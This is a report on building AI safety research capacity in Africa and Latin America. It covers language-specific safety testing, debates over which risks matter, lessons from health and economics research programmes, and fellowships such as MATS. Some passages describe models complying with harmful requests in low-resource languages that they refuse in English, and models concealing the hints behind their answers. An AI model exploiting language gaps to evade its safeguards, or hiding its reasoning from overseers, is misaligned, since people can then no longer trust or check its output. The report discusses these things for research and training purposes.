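Recognizing insults also requires local knowledge. A word that a dictionary lists as a people's neutral name may be a slur in the next district. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test across 11 cultures in which smaller models looked safe by standard toxicity measures but gave answers that local annotators found insensitive or harmful. Training the models on those annotators' preferences substantially reduced the problem. In Singapore, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, developers built a content filter around local categories of harm and Singlish, a local mixture of English and other languages. The filter outperformed commercial ones across 17 benchmarks, and adding crudely translated training data made it worse.

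People who know a country can also judge which institutions a lie would damage. Segun and colleagues note that during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false beliefs led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. A false story about a clinic might do far more harm in a town that suspects the government of spreading the disease than in one that trusts its doctors. Models are poor at sorting harms like these. When Azime and colleagues had them assign harmful requests to one of ten types, none scored above 60% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

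Automated graders cannot yet replace native speakers. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers, 250 per language, and compared the majority verdict with GPT-4.1's. The two agreed on 79.8% of Swahili answers but only 57.0% of Amharic ones. A newer grader, Gemini 3.5, reached 62.6% in Amharic. Agreement may be lower in Amharic because models split its script into more pieces than Latin letters. A team that relied on these graders without an Amharic speaker would mislabel roughly four in ten Amharic answers and could not tell which ones.

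### The dispute over which risks to study

A researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo also has to decide which dangers deserve attention. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that discussions of AI safety have focused too much on "speculative existential risks" and too little on harms already happening. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further, arguing that talk of human extinction takes money, attention and legitimacy away from people already hurt by existing systems.

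How far work on runaway AI displaces work on bias probably depends on the resource. A summit has a fixed number of hours, so discussing runaway AI leaves less time for biased lending software. Money is less clear-cut, because a donor who gives because of extinction risk might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, in which case research on bias has lost nothing. Okolo doesn't measure the displacement. The essay's strongest point, that common tests of AI systems lean heavily on American law, history and culture, doesn't depend on it or on which risks one cares about most.

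Other scholars think poorer countries should study catastrophic risk for themselves. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, object to the assumption that Global South countries can have only a marginal influence on whether AI causes a global catastrophe. They make four claims:

- Some of these countries could host the supercomputers or data centres that train very capable models. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
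- Companies may continue to hire people there to rate models' answers, a step in training known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- Developers there could take a powerful open-weight model and train it further, with dangerous results.
- These countries have shaped international rules before, for example by arguing that public health should come before drug patents, and could do so again for AI.

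The first three claims concern possible sources of danger, so they are as much reasons for a country to regulate as to do research. They also differ in how widely they apply. Few countries can afford a supercomputer big enough to matter, and the claim about human raters weakens if AI systems take over the rating. The claim about open-weight models applies almost anywhere with skilled engineers and enough computing power. The diplomatic claim is based on an analogy with climate and patent negotiations, but it applies to small countries too, because they can act in coalitions. Abungu and colleagues also ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, which could lead them to oppose strict safety rules.

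*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six ways in which very advanced AI could make existing weaknesses worse: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and loss of control over AI systems that don't share human values. The economic risk arises because many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones through factories, call centres and IT services. If AI makes the same work cheaper to do in rich countries, companies can bring it home, and the poorer countries lose both jobs and export income.

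Five of these six dangers are more severe versions of problems that many countries already have. Studying how today's chatbots spread rumours in a civil war also helps prepare for what a more capable system could do, so the choice between present and future harms is often less stark than the dispute suggests. The choice remains real for the sixth danger, because research on detecting deceptive AI systems doesn't help someone who was refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

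*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* takes the broadest view of safety. Segun and colleagues treat it as both technical and social, covering threats to "the security of both humanity and the environment". They group African concerns under the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole). These concerns include police use of facial recognition in Uganda, hate speech and deepfakes during Ethiopia's Tigray war, lost jobs, the environmental costs of AI, and dependence on American and Chinese companies for cloud computing.

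Their evidence is uneven. Their report that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts producing comments to influence Ghana's presidential election comes from the company's own investigation. For their claim that AI-altered audio and bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, they cite a BBC article whose title concerns misinformation about academic qualifications. The Ebola case shows what disinformation can do, but it is little evidence of what AI contributes. Gaps like these are a reason for research in the region, such as measuring how much of the disinformation in a Kenyan election AI produced.

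A definition this wide can leave a small research community without priorities, but it doesn't set present harms against catastrophic risks. Abungu and Adan, who wrote the 2023 paper on catastrophic risk, also co-wrote the African agenda.

In Latin America, work on AI safety takes three broad approaches. In the first, researchers join laboratories, fellowships and think tanks abroad and work on those institutions' questions. The second is to build models and computing power that belong to the region. LatamGPT, which the Chilean research centre CENIA coordinates, is an open model trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. Its main aims are sovereignty and representation, and CENIA doesn't appear to have published systematic safety tests.

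The third posture is to reshape the agenda by adapting foreign methods to local problems, which Brazilian modernists of the 1920s called *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. One example is MiJaBench, a safety test in English and Portuguese from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It applies a standard method, checking whether models refuse harmful requests, to the unusual question of whether refusals depend on which minority group a request targets. Refusals often differ sharply between groups, and that finding is as useful to developers in California as to those in Brazil.

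### Comparative advantage and its limits

An obvious way to divide safety research is by comparative advantage, so that each project goes to the researchers who give up the least other work to do it. A researcher in Kano can easily judge an answer in Hausa, while a Berkeley team without a Hausa speaker can't. Even if the Berkeley team is better at everything else, both sides gain if the Kano researcher takes the Hausa project.

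That is sound advice for choosing one project, but it's risky as a plan for a career or a region. A researcher who spends ten years checking translations and labelling answers will become very good at both, while researchers elsewhere get practice at deciding what the field should study. Research on AI bias already has something like this pattern, with Americans leading most of the work on general methods. A specialist in refusal gaps may also have much less to study in a few years if commercial models keep improving in African languages as fast as they have since GPT-3.5.

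The advantage also depends more on who does the work than on where they do it. Azime and Alabi work at Saarland University in Germany, and Akinode at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Both teams relied on native speakers, and Azime and colleagues recruited theirs from the countries concerned. Good research on language gaps can therefore be done without creating many research posts in Africa. The case for working locally is stronger when the research needs continuous local knowledge, such as this month's rumours or the current nickname for a poison.

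Buenos Aires is the clearest evidence against confining newcomers to local topics. Spanish is one of the ten widely used languages in Aziz and colleagues' test, so Argentine researchers have no great linguistic advantage. Members of the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, a community of a couple of hundred people around the city's main university, have worked on some of the field's central questions. These include whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, and whether a debate between two AI systems can help people judge answers that are too hard to check directly. The work is early, much of it done in short research competitions and workshop papers and some of it with established researchers abroad, but it shows that people can start on these questions without moving to California.

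Language research can lead to the same questions. Aziz and colleagues began with the practical problem that models answer harmful requests in Yoruba or Khmer that they would refuse in English. This led them to study how a model can carry a signal that a request is harmful and still comply, which matters for alignment in every language. A Kiswahili speaker in Nairobi who notices an odd pattern of refusals could investigate it just as deeply, given a mentor who encourages questions about causes and access to a model whose internals they can inspect.

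## What health and development programmes show about building research capacity

African health researchers and economists have long lacked supervisors, equipment and employers that leave time for research, as a safety researcher in Nairobi does today. *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* (Kasprowicz, Jeffery and colleagues, 2023) reports that the British government and the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, spent £873 million between 2016 and 2021 on programmes dedicated to building research capacity in low- and middle-income countries. These programmes provide many designs that AI safety could copy, but much less evidence about which ones work.

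### How DELTAS Africa works

One of the largest programmes is DELTAS Africa (Developing Excellence in Leadership, Training and Science in Africa), funded by Wellcome and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. According to the Science for Africa Foundation's *DELTAS Africa*, the first phase began in 2015 and gave $100 million to 11 groups of researchers at 54 institutions. These groups trained or mentored more than 1,500 people, from undergraduates to senior scientists. Wellcome's *Grants awarded* puts the second phase, from 2023 to 2026, at $70 million for 14 groups.

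African institutions run the programme with British money. The African Academy of Sciences managed the first phase, and the Science for Africa Foundation manages the second. Grants usually go to consortia, each with a hub institution in Africa, where the director works, and partner institutions in other countries. *Consortium management structures, processes, and approaches* (Tagoe, Molyneux and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with the directors and managers of ten first-phase consortia, which had between four and 14 partner institutions each. In most cases an established health researcher had started the consortium, often by approaching people from earlier projects.

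Health and development programmes train researchers by having them work on research projects. For example, a consortium studying tuberculosis in several countries might give parts of the work to interns, master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows (researchers who have recently finished a PhD). Each trainee gets a working laboratory, a supervisor who needs the results, and colleagues a few years ahead. A student with an ordinary scholarship would have to find all of these separately.

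Besides students, DELTAS pays for facilities, equipment and research management. Mutua, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*, examined the programme's internal documents. Partner universities could apply for grants to improve seminar rooms, libraries and internet connections, or to buy computers and statistical software. One document describes money for two or three research hubs to buy laboratory equipment or set up a research management office. The staff of such an office handle budgets, contracts and reports to funders, which scientists would otherwise do themselves. Kasprowicz and colleagues consider research management a neglected and highly effective use of money because it helps every project in an institution.

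The programme's designers wanted universities to take over some of these costs. DELTAS paid for the first subscription to anti-plagiarism software, and the universities promised to renew it. It also funded postdoctoral posts, which many African universities did not have. One consortium persuaded its university to add the position to its regular staff structure, and the university then hired all of the consortium's first-phase fellows. Decisions like this need approval from university leaders, so the programme's plans included meetings with vice-chancellors every two years.

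Universities can still be difficult partners. One consortium director told Kasprowicz and colleagues that working with universities had not gone very well, because they allow little time for research and have rigid rules. A grant can pay for someone to cover a lecturer's teaching. If it doesn't, colleagues have to take over the classes. One paper that Mutua and colleagues reviewed describes departments that struggled to cover teaching after junior staff left for postdoctoral training.

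Helping weak institutions also conflicts with getting results quickly. Reviewers told one director in Tagoe and colleagues' study to cut the budget and concentrate on the countries most likely to deliver. Consortia responded by sorting their partners into two tiers. Stronger partners generally became co-applicants, with a share of the money and partial ownership of the programme, while weaker ones became collaborators and usually received only enough to cover their costs. A programme that has to show results within five years therefore tends to favour the institutions that need it least. The second phase deliberately pairs strong institutions with weaker ones, but institutions in South Africa and Kenya lead seven of the 14 consortia, according to a list from the Science for Africa Foundation.

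### The African Economic Research Consortium

The African Economic Research Consortium (AERC), founded in 1988 and based in Nairobi, started from a different problem. Few African universities had enough economists to teach a good master's degree, let alone a PhD. *AERC Evaluation Report* (Bhorat and Hoekman, 2024) describes an arrangement in which partner universities teach the core courses to a common standard, and their students then take joint specialised courses that no single department could staff. These joint courses were mostly residential until the pandemic moved them online. AERC now plans to combine residential and online teaching because it can no longer afford to bring everyone together.

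AERC also supports economists at the start of their careers. They apply with a research proposal, receive advice from senior economists, and present their work at workshops held twice a year.

Between 2008 and 2023 AERC's degree programmes produced 4,259 graduates, including about 400 with PhDs. Roughly 70% were men. Many graduates went to work for governments, central banks and universities, and some of those at universities now teach with AERC's course materials. AERC reports that universities have copied its PhD structure, which combines courses with a thesis, in other subjects.

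AERC's research record is weaker. Bhorat and Hoekman compared AERC with UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute in Helsinki with a similar budget, which produced five times as many working papers a year. Even after they allowed for the 40% to 45% of AERC's budget that goes to graduate training, UNU-WIDER produced more than twice as many. The comparison is rough because it ignores the papers' quality, and AERC's mentors don't generally expect beginners to produce publishable work. AERC also did little to help people find its papers. Bhorat and Hoekman could not find any from after 2000 on RePEc, an index that economists commonly use.

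AERC's funding has fallen to about two-thirds of its level a decade ago, even though private foundations have been spending more in Africa. This is partly because the original shortage has eased. Sub-Saharan Africa had 178 universities in 1988 and now has more than 830, with about 200 economics departments. AERC probably trained the staff of some of the research institutes that now compete with it for grants. Bhorat and Hoekman recommend that AERC shift money from training to research. They also say it did not carry out important recommendations from earlier evaluators, partly because its governance is complicated, with an 18-member board, a 12-member programme committee and several smaller bodies.

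It is hard to know how many of the 4,259 graduates would have become economists without AERC, because universities were expanding across the region anyway and Bhorat and Hoekman don't estimate the number. The joint courses are the most convincing evidence of AERC's effect because they gave students something their own universities could not offer.

### How good the evidence is

*Institutionalizing research capacity strengthening in LMICs* (Vicente-Crespo, Agunbiade and colleagues, 2021) examines how universities make gains in research capacity last. Its searches, covering 2011 to 2018, produced 4,052 citations, but only 19 papers, on 14 programmes, described an attempt to change an institution or group as well as the individuals in it. None of the programmes assessed its outcomes using a theory of change, an explicit account of how each activity should lead to a result.

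Nine of the programmes reported more publications, and six reported a higher proportion of staff with PhDs. But the papers did not connect these results to particular activities. If a university runs writing workshops, improves its library and pays staff a bonus for each article, a later rise in publications doesn't show which of these helped, or whether output would have risen anyway. Only one paper, from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, acknowledged that other activities at the same institution might have contributed.

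The research diploma at Komfo Anokye Teaching Hospital in Ghana, described earlier, is one of the 14 programmes. The review's source is a conference abstract reporting that the programme no longer needed outside money after ten years. That is an achievement, but a short report by people involved in the programme can't show why it succeeded.

The review is also incomplete. All 14 programmes were in health, although the search was open to other fields. This surprised Vicente-Crespo and colleagues, who knew of long-standing programmes in agriculture and economics, including AERC.

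Poor measurement is part of the problem. Pulford, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the outcome and impact of research capacity strengthening initiatives*, collected 668 indicators from 32 publications and reports. They sorted them into three kinds:

- **Outputs** are things a programme directly controls, such as how many people it trains in academic writing. There were 265 of these.
- **Outcomes** are changes in behaviour or performance that the programme could reasonably have caused, such as how many papers those people go on to publish. There were 400.
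- **Impacts** are longer-term changes related to the programme's ultimate aim, such as fewer deaths from a disease. There were three.

Pulford and colleagues then checked whether each outcome indicator implied something measurable, defined the measure clearly, would show change, and specified a time period. Only six of the 400 passed all four tests, including "Number of competitive grants won per year". Some that failed, such as how easily people can get hold of local research, named something worth knowing but not how to measure it. They acknowledge that the tests favour quantitative indicators, so an indicator that failed could still be useful to someone who interviews researchers.

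Pulford and colleagues found more indicators for institutions (265) than for individuals (225). This seems to conflict with Bates and colleagues' earlier finding that funders' indicators concentrate on individuals. But the institutional indicators were often vague, so evaluators seem to agree that institutions matter but not on how to measure them. Only 7% of outcome indicators for research management and support had a clearly defined measure, compared with 56% of those for research funding.

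Kasprowicz and colleagues studied how four DELTAS consortia monitored their own work. Their plans contained 29 to 87 indicators each, 222 in all. Of these, 202 were quantitative, and only one measured impact. The consortia never used 35 of the indicators, mainly because they didn't know how to collect the data or decided the indicator wasn't useful. Only ten indicators concerned supervision and mentorship, and two of the plans had none. That is a serious gap if students depend on good professors as much as Waldinger's study of German universities suggests.

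Cole, Aslanyan and colleagues (2014) write in *Dilemmas of evaluation* that many funders gave rigorous monitoring and evaluation a low priority. They recommend measuring chosen indicators at the start of a project, because evaluators otherwise have to reconstruct the starting point from memory and old records.

Funders can also discourage honesty. One DELTAS director told Kasprowicz and colleagues that when the consortium reported its difficulties, it was judged to be delivering too little. If funders only monitor results, the director said, "we will just show what we want you to see". This is one person's complaint, but it may help explain why none of the 19 papers in Vicente-Crespo and colleagues' review described a failure.

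More recent reviews have found much the same. Mutua and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on research capacity in African universities. Thirteen were commentaries, and another 13 relied on interviews alone. The remaining six combined surveys with interviews, reanalysed existing evaluation data, or used only a survey. The reviewers included commentaries to collect ideas about how programmes work that they could test later.

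*The development and utility of frameworks designed to evaluate research capacity building* (King, Ottrey and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine published frameworks for evaluating research capacity in health care and 37 studies that used one. Thirty-one of the studies used the same 2005 framework, and most of the 37 used only parts of the one they chose. Evaluators therefore have plenty of guidance but haven't used it consistently enough to make programmes easy to compare.

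Comparing people who received support with similar people who didn't would give better evidence. The African Doctoral Dissertation Research Fellowship, which supports PhD students in Africa, could have made this comparison. *Strengthening local health research capacity in Africa* (Kabiru, Izugbara and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than 750 people applied in the fellowship's first five years and fewer than a fifth received funding. In a 2012 survey, 25 of 28 graduates were working in their home countries and 22 had published in a peer-reviewed journal within three years of the award. But the programme had selected these graduates, and strong applicants might have published anyway.

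If the selectors had scored every application and funded everyone above a certain score, an evaluator could compare the fellows just above that score with the almost equally good applicants just below it. Any large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires little more than a record of the scores and a survey of rejected applicants, although a small fellowship would have to combine applicants from several years.

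### What successful programmes have in common

People often cite certain features to explain why a programme worked. The table shows how much support each has in the two reviews of university programmes.

| Feature | Support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backing from institutional leaders | 12 of the 32 papers in Mutua and colleagues | Interviews, case studies and opinion |
| Protected research time | 12 of the 32 papers | Interviews, case studies and opinion |
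| Permanent research careers | 6 of the 32 papers, and one university that hired its DELTAS fellows | Interviews, opinion and one detailed example |
| Local leadership and support | Programmes in Malawi and Mozambique in Vicente-Crespo and colleagues | Opinions of people reporting on their own programmes |
| Generous or lasting funding | Programmes in Uganda, China and South Africa in Vicente-Crespo and colleagues | Opinions of people reporting on their own programmes |

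The evidence for these features includes no comparison with similar programmes that lacked them. The published programmes were all reported as successes, so nobody can check whether failed programmes had the same features. If enthusiastic vice-chancellors were just as common in failed programmes, their enthusiasm would not explain why the others succeeded.

Long-term funding and support from vice-chancellors may partly result from a programme's success as well as contribute to it. Donors renew grants that seem to be going well, and vice-chancellors are more likely to support a programme that is already bringing money and prestige to the university.

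Protected research time is the most plausible feature because it is easy to see how it works. A lecturer who teaches all week and marks essays at the weekend can't do much research, however good their training was. Researchers who report this problem know their own working conditions better than an outside evaluator would.

There is a good argument for local leadership but little direct evidence. *African-led health research and capacity building* argues that Africans are often, though not always, best placed to identify the most pressing local problems. *How international research consortia can strengthen organisations' research systems* describes IMPALA, a £7 million programme on lung health and tuberculosis with 22 partner organisations, led by a research institute in the Global North. Comparing its results with those of the African-led DELTAS programme would reveal little about the effect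 of leadership, because IMPALA was much smaller and had different aims.

The African Economic Research Consortium has had more than three decades of funding, a base in Nairobi, and African researchers who help set its agenda. It became good at training economists but, despite these advantages, remained weak at producing research.

### What carries over to AI safety

Applying evidence from health and economics to AI safety is partly guesswork, but many of the practical arrangements would carry over easily. For example, a consortium for testing AI systems in Kiswahili could have a hub at a university in Nairobi and partners in Kampala and Dar es Salaam. One doctoral student would study how to grade answers, and another would look inside open-weight models to find out why refusals fail. The grant would also pay for annotators, a finance officer, secure storage for harmful outputs, and replacement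 teachers to cover the supervisors' classes. The university would agree in advance to take over one of the postdoctoral posts, so that the graduate from the earlier fellowship example would have somewhere to continue working after the mentor has moved on.

The greatest difference is who needs the results. A malaria researcher in Mali has patients nearby, hospitals that treat them and a health ministry that has to decide which treatments to buy. In Ghana, the health ministry eventually took over funding the hospital diploma. African economists were also in demand when AERC began its work, because several African economies were in crisis. Inflation in Central Africa averaged 923% a year between 1990 and 1994. Finance ministries and central banks needed people who understood the problem, and some central banks helped pay for AERC.

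If a Kiswahili refusal test finds a dangerous gap, the company that can fix it is probably in another country and has no obligation to respond. A Kenyan hospital could still use the results to choose between two chatbots, and a regulator could ask sellers to meet a minimum standard, but few such organisations are used to commissioning or reading safety research yet. A new consortium would do well to involve one or two of them from the start, much as the Mozambican programme included government ministries. They could help decide what to test and might eventually pay for some of the testing.

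This approach won't work for every kind of AI safety research. A mathematician in Kampala who studies how to control very advanced AI systems may never have a local customer, because the results could matter everywhere and no Ugandan ministry has a special reason to pay for them. Such work is closer to basic science and will probably depend on universities, foreign funders and major labs for much longer.

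Existing science funders could provide part of the money. fundsforNGOs' *SGCI Multilateral Research Call advancing Africa's Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026) describes a Canadian-backed call for research projects covering several African countries. The call offers each consortium member 50,000 to 300,000 Canadian dollars, and AI and digital technologies are among its five fields. Safety researchers could apply by presenting their project as research on whether an AI system works reliably in African hospitals or schools. They would then compete with teams proposing to build such systems, whose benefits are easier to explain.

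AI also changes faster than most diseases. A doctorate can take four years, and by then companies may have replaced the models that the student tested in the first year. The student's skill at designing a fair comparison or spotting a bad label will last longer than the results, so training should concentrate on those skills. Fixed indicators would be a particular problem. Even the DELTAS consortia abandoned some of theirs, and indicators written around today's chatbots could become outdated within a year or two.

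Equipment, however, can be much cheaper for AI safety research than for health research. A tuberculosis laboratory needs specialised instruments, safe handling of samples and a steady supply of chemicals. Dahir's Somali test needed none of these. For projects of this size, a consortium can spend more of its budget on people, and a small university can do a complete study without waiting for access to a central laboratory. Work on the largest models is far more expensive, so a consortium that also wants to do that work still has a reason to share equipment.

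AI safety also has fewer established institutions to build on. Three of the four DELTAS consortia that Kasprowicz and colleagues studied had existed in some form since 2008 or 2009 and could use laboratories and supervisors that earlier grants had paid for. Most African universities have no comparable group in AI safety. In this respect the field looks more like African economics in 1988, so AERC's joint courses are an attractive place to start. If a computer science department in Accra has nobody who can teach students how to examine a model's internals, it could send two students to a course shared with ten other universities. Together, the universities would need only a few specialist teachers.

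The universities would have to agree to count the course towards a degree. Otherwise students would have to take it on top of a full workload, and those with jobs or families would be the first to drop out. AERC's partners had economics departments that already wanted better-trained economists, but the organisers of an AI safety course would have to persuade computer science departments that the subject belongs in their degrees at all.

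## Training and mentorship in AI safety

Few university degrees cover AI safety, so most newcomers learn it through courses, workshops and fellowships run by non-profits. A typical path starts with an introductory course and a reading group, followed by a short project, a mentored fellowship and, for some people, a job.

### From a first course to a first project

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) offers a 13-week introductory course. Students read for about three hours a week, attend a two-and-a-half-hour class on Fridays, and finish with a small project under a mentor. AI Safety Hub Nigeria offers a free four-week introductory course online and also coaches people individually on applications to fellowships abroad. Courses like these are cheap to start because the reading lists already exist. Discussion leaders have to correct misunderstandings but don't need to be researchers.

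BAISH has a club where members present papers. It also holds a weekly workshop where they rebuild recent experiments in code, because reading about experiments doesn't teach anyone to run them. A student whose result differs from the published one has to work out whether the problem is in the code, the paper's description of the method, or the original finding. Someone who has done this before can often suggest where to look first, which might save a beginner weeks.

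The next step is often a hackathon, a competition in which teams complete a small project over a weekend. In June 2026 AI Safety México held one in Mérida and Guadalajara. It was part of an event that Apart Research, which organises hackathons, ran with partners in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Sixty-five people came to the Mexican hackathon, none with research experience in AI safety, and submitted 19 projects. It cost only about $35 per person because universities and a state government lent the venues and the organisers volunteered.

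Many participants expected to build a product. The six mentors learned this in a practice session on the first day, early enough to steer teams towards research questions. Of the 19 projects, one reached the top 20% of the whole competition and four reached the top 50%. If the projects had been average, about four would have reached the top 20% and nine or ten the top 50%, so the Mexican teams did worse than average, as might be expected of beginners. One team won a place in Apart's longer fellowship. At this price, a hackathon is a good way to find people who want to continue, though a weekend is too short to show whether they can do research.

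### What a mentor supplies

A mentor usually starts by helping a student narrow their research question. For example, a student might want to know whether chatbots lie, which is too broad a question to settle in three months. A mentor might suggest adding a misleading hint to 100 exam questions and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changes the model's answer.

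Suppose the student finds that the model changed 30 answers without mentioning the hint, and concludes that it concealed its reasons 30 times. The mentor asks how many answers change when the student asks the model the original questions twice without the hint. If 20 do, ordinary variation between runs could explain most of the finding. Without the mentor, the student would have learned this from a hostile reviewer months later, after the money was spent.

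Some of what mentors know isn't written down. Ryan Kidd, the co-founder and current head of MATS, argues that training researchers often requires an apprenticeship with "illegible knowledge transfer" from a small group of mentors. In the example, the mentor might know that another group tried the same test and gave up because the models kept recognising the hints as a trick.

Mentors also provide references. A mentor who has seen a student abandon a favourite result after a failed check can tell an employer about it, even though the finished paper doesn't show it. References matter most when the student applies for a selective fellowship or a job.

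### How MATS selects and trains fellows

MATS publishes enough about its selection and alumni to serve as a reference case. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, pays fellows $19,200 and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. Fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, as well as written messages. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows their progress and helps when they get stuck. After the programme, fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for another six to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of recent applicants received it.

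An hour a week with a mentor is not much, and fellows also learn a great deal from one another. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring.

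Getting into MATS has become much harder. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Removing duplicates leaves 2,203 applicants for the tenth cohort. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 804 of them (36.5%) reached the last stage and 126 received offers, which is 5.7% of all applicants and 15.7% of those in the last stage. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15%.

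These figures come from an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, whose written conclusions sometimes contradict its tables, which are more reliable. A language model grades the applications before any mentor reads them (MATS, 2026). For experimental work, research skills count for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The research score is then multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.6 if distant.

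Two applicants who would otherwise have identical marks on every part can score differently because one has studied chatbots and the other river flooding. If the grader treats flooding as distant, the second applicant's research mark falls by 40% and the total score by 20%. Few people in Nairobi have had the chance to do directly relevant research, so even a small project on a safety question could help applicants there considerably.

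Selection is also noisy. In three MATS cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, who were all fairly strong, so the scores probably do better at separating strong applicants from weak ones. But luck evidently plays a large part in which strong applicants get in.

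Trusted recommendations may matter in MATS's admissions as they do in hiring. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were listed by at least one mentor for an offer or the waiting list, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The figures were 11.3% for applicants with a referee in academic AI research and 7.1% for those without.

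People with a referee at a safety organisation have usually worked in the field already, so they may simply be better prepared. The reference was much less informative in the last stage. Given one listed and one unlisted finalist in experimental work, knowing which had such a referee would identify the listed one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Reapplying also seems to help. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 15.2% of returning applicants made a mentor's list, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some returning applicants had improved since their last attempt, and the weakest of those rejected earlier may not have tried again. Reapplying is also easier for people who can afford another half-year of unpaid preparation.

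MATS reports that about half its fellows are international. That half includes Canadians and Germans, so the figure doesn't show how many fellows come from low- and middle-income countries.

### What alumni report

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Moving from the fellowship to a job can still be difficult. According to MATS, mentors thought 41% of the winter 2023–24 fellows could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year. The fellows named their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles.

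In 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered another survey about how the program had helped them. In MATS's table of the answers, better research or technical skills come first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21), but the accompanying text ranks connections and the CV above skills. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers are consistent with what employers say about hiring. A good course in Nairobi could teach many of the same skills, but providing the connections would be harder.

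### When the United States refuses a visa

MATS sponsors foreign fellows for the J-1, an American visa for exchange visitors. If a fellow can't get one, MATS can probably offer a desk in its London office, but it doesn't help with British visas. London is therefore a good alternative for fellows who can enter Britain without a visa, but the rest have to apply for a British visa on their own. Offers for winter 2027 go out in early to mid-November and the programme starts on 19 January, so those fellows have about ten weeks for both applications.

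Other London programmes may not help much more. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship there, makes obtaining the right documents "the sole responsibility of the fellows". The remaining option at MATS is to take part remotely, which depends mainly on whether the mentor agrees. Remote fellows still work with their mentor, but they miss the daily contact with peers that alumni valued highly.

### Programmes outside the main centres

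The longer fellowships differ greatly in size and pay. The table combines the MATS figures with those from BAISH, AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety.

| Fellowship | Length | Fellows | Support for each fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Berkeley and London, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 126 offers | $15,000, housing, meals and travel |
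| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 6 months, part-time | 6 in 2025, then 15 | $600 a month |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town, early 2026 | 3 months | 10 | About $9,400, housing, meals and travel |
| PIBBSS winter fellowship, Cape Town, 2026–27 | About 3 months | About 20 | $3,000 a month, housing, workday meals and flights |

AISAR (AI Safety Argentina) is a scholarship for master's students and recent graduates at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant to connect the scholars with established researchers at the university's computer science institute. Six stipends for six months total $21,600, so the grant must also have covered other costs or later scholars.

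BAISH supports the scholarship and provides the earlier steps. Its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow* reports that more than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses, and that BAISH has helped five members, including its own directors, get full-time AI safety jobs and 20 get places in fellowships and training programmes elsewhere. Eight of those 20 places were at ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps. Sixteen volunteers do most of the work. BAISH wants $27,000 to pay the equivalent of one and a half senior staff for six months, because it thinks its main constraint is a shortage of senior people with enough time.

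The Cape Town fellowship was much more selective than MATS, accepting about one in 100 of its more than 1,000 applicants. AI Safety South Africa budgeted about $20,500 per fellow for everything, including stipends, housing and research managers' salaries. MATS's winter stipend alone is nearly that much. The organisers chose Cape Town partly because it suited researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere.

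According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows came from eight countries, including South Africa, Sudan, India, Switzerland and the United States. The work they presented included a test of whether AI agents know when it is appropriate to share private information. None of the eight mentors the foundation names works at an African institution. Much of the benefit to South Africa may therefore come from local staff having learned to select fellows, manage research and run a three-month programme. The PIBBSS fellowship, which began in Cape Town in November 2026, can draw on the city's experience of hosting one such programme.

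The ILINA Program in Kenya takes recent African graduates through a seminar and then a mentored research project on AI and other global catastrophic risks. Its 2026 listing, *Junior Research Fellowship*, describes a governance track and a technical track. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers asked donors for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. They say they have a good record of getting Africans into leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but they give no numbers.

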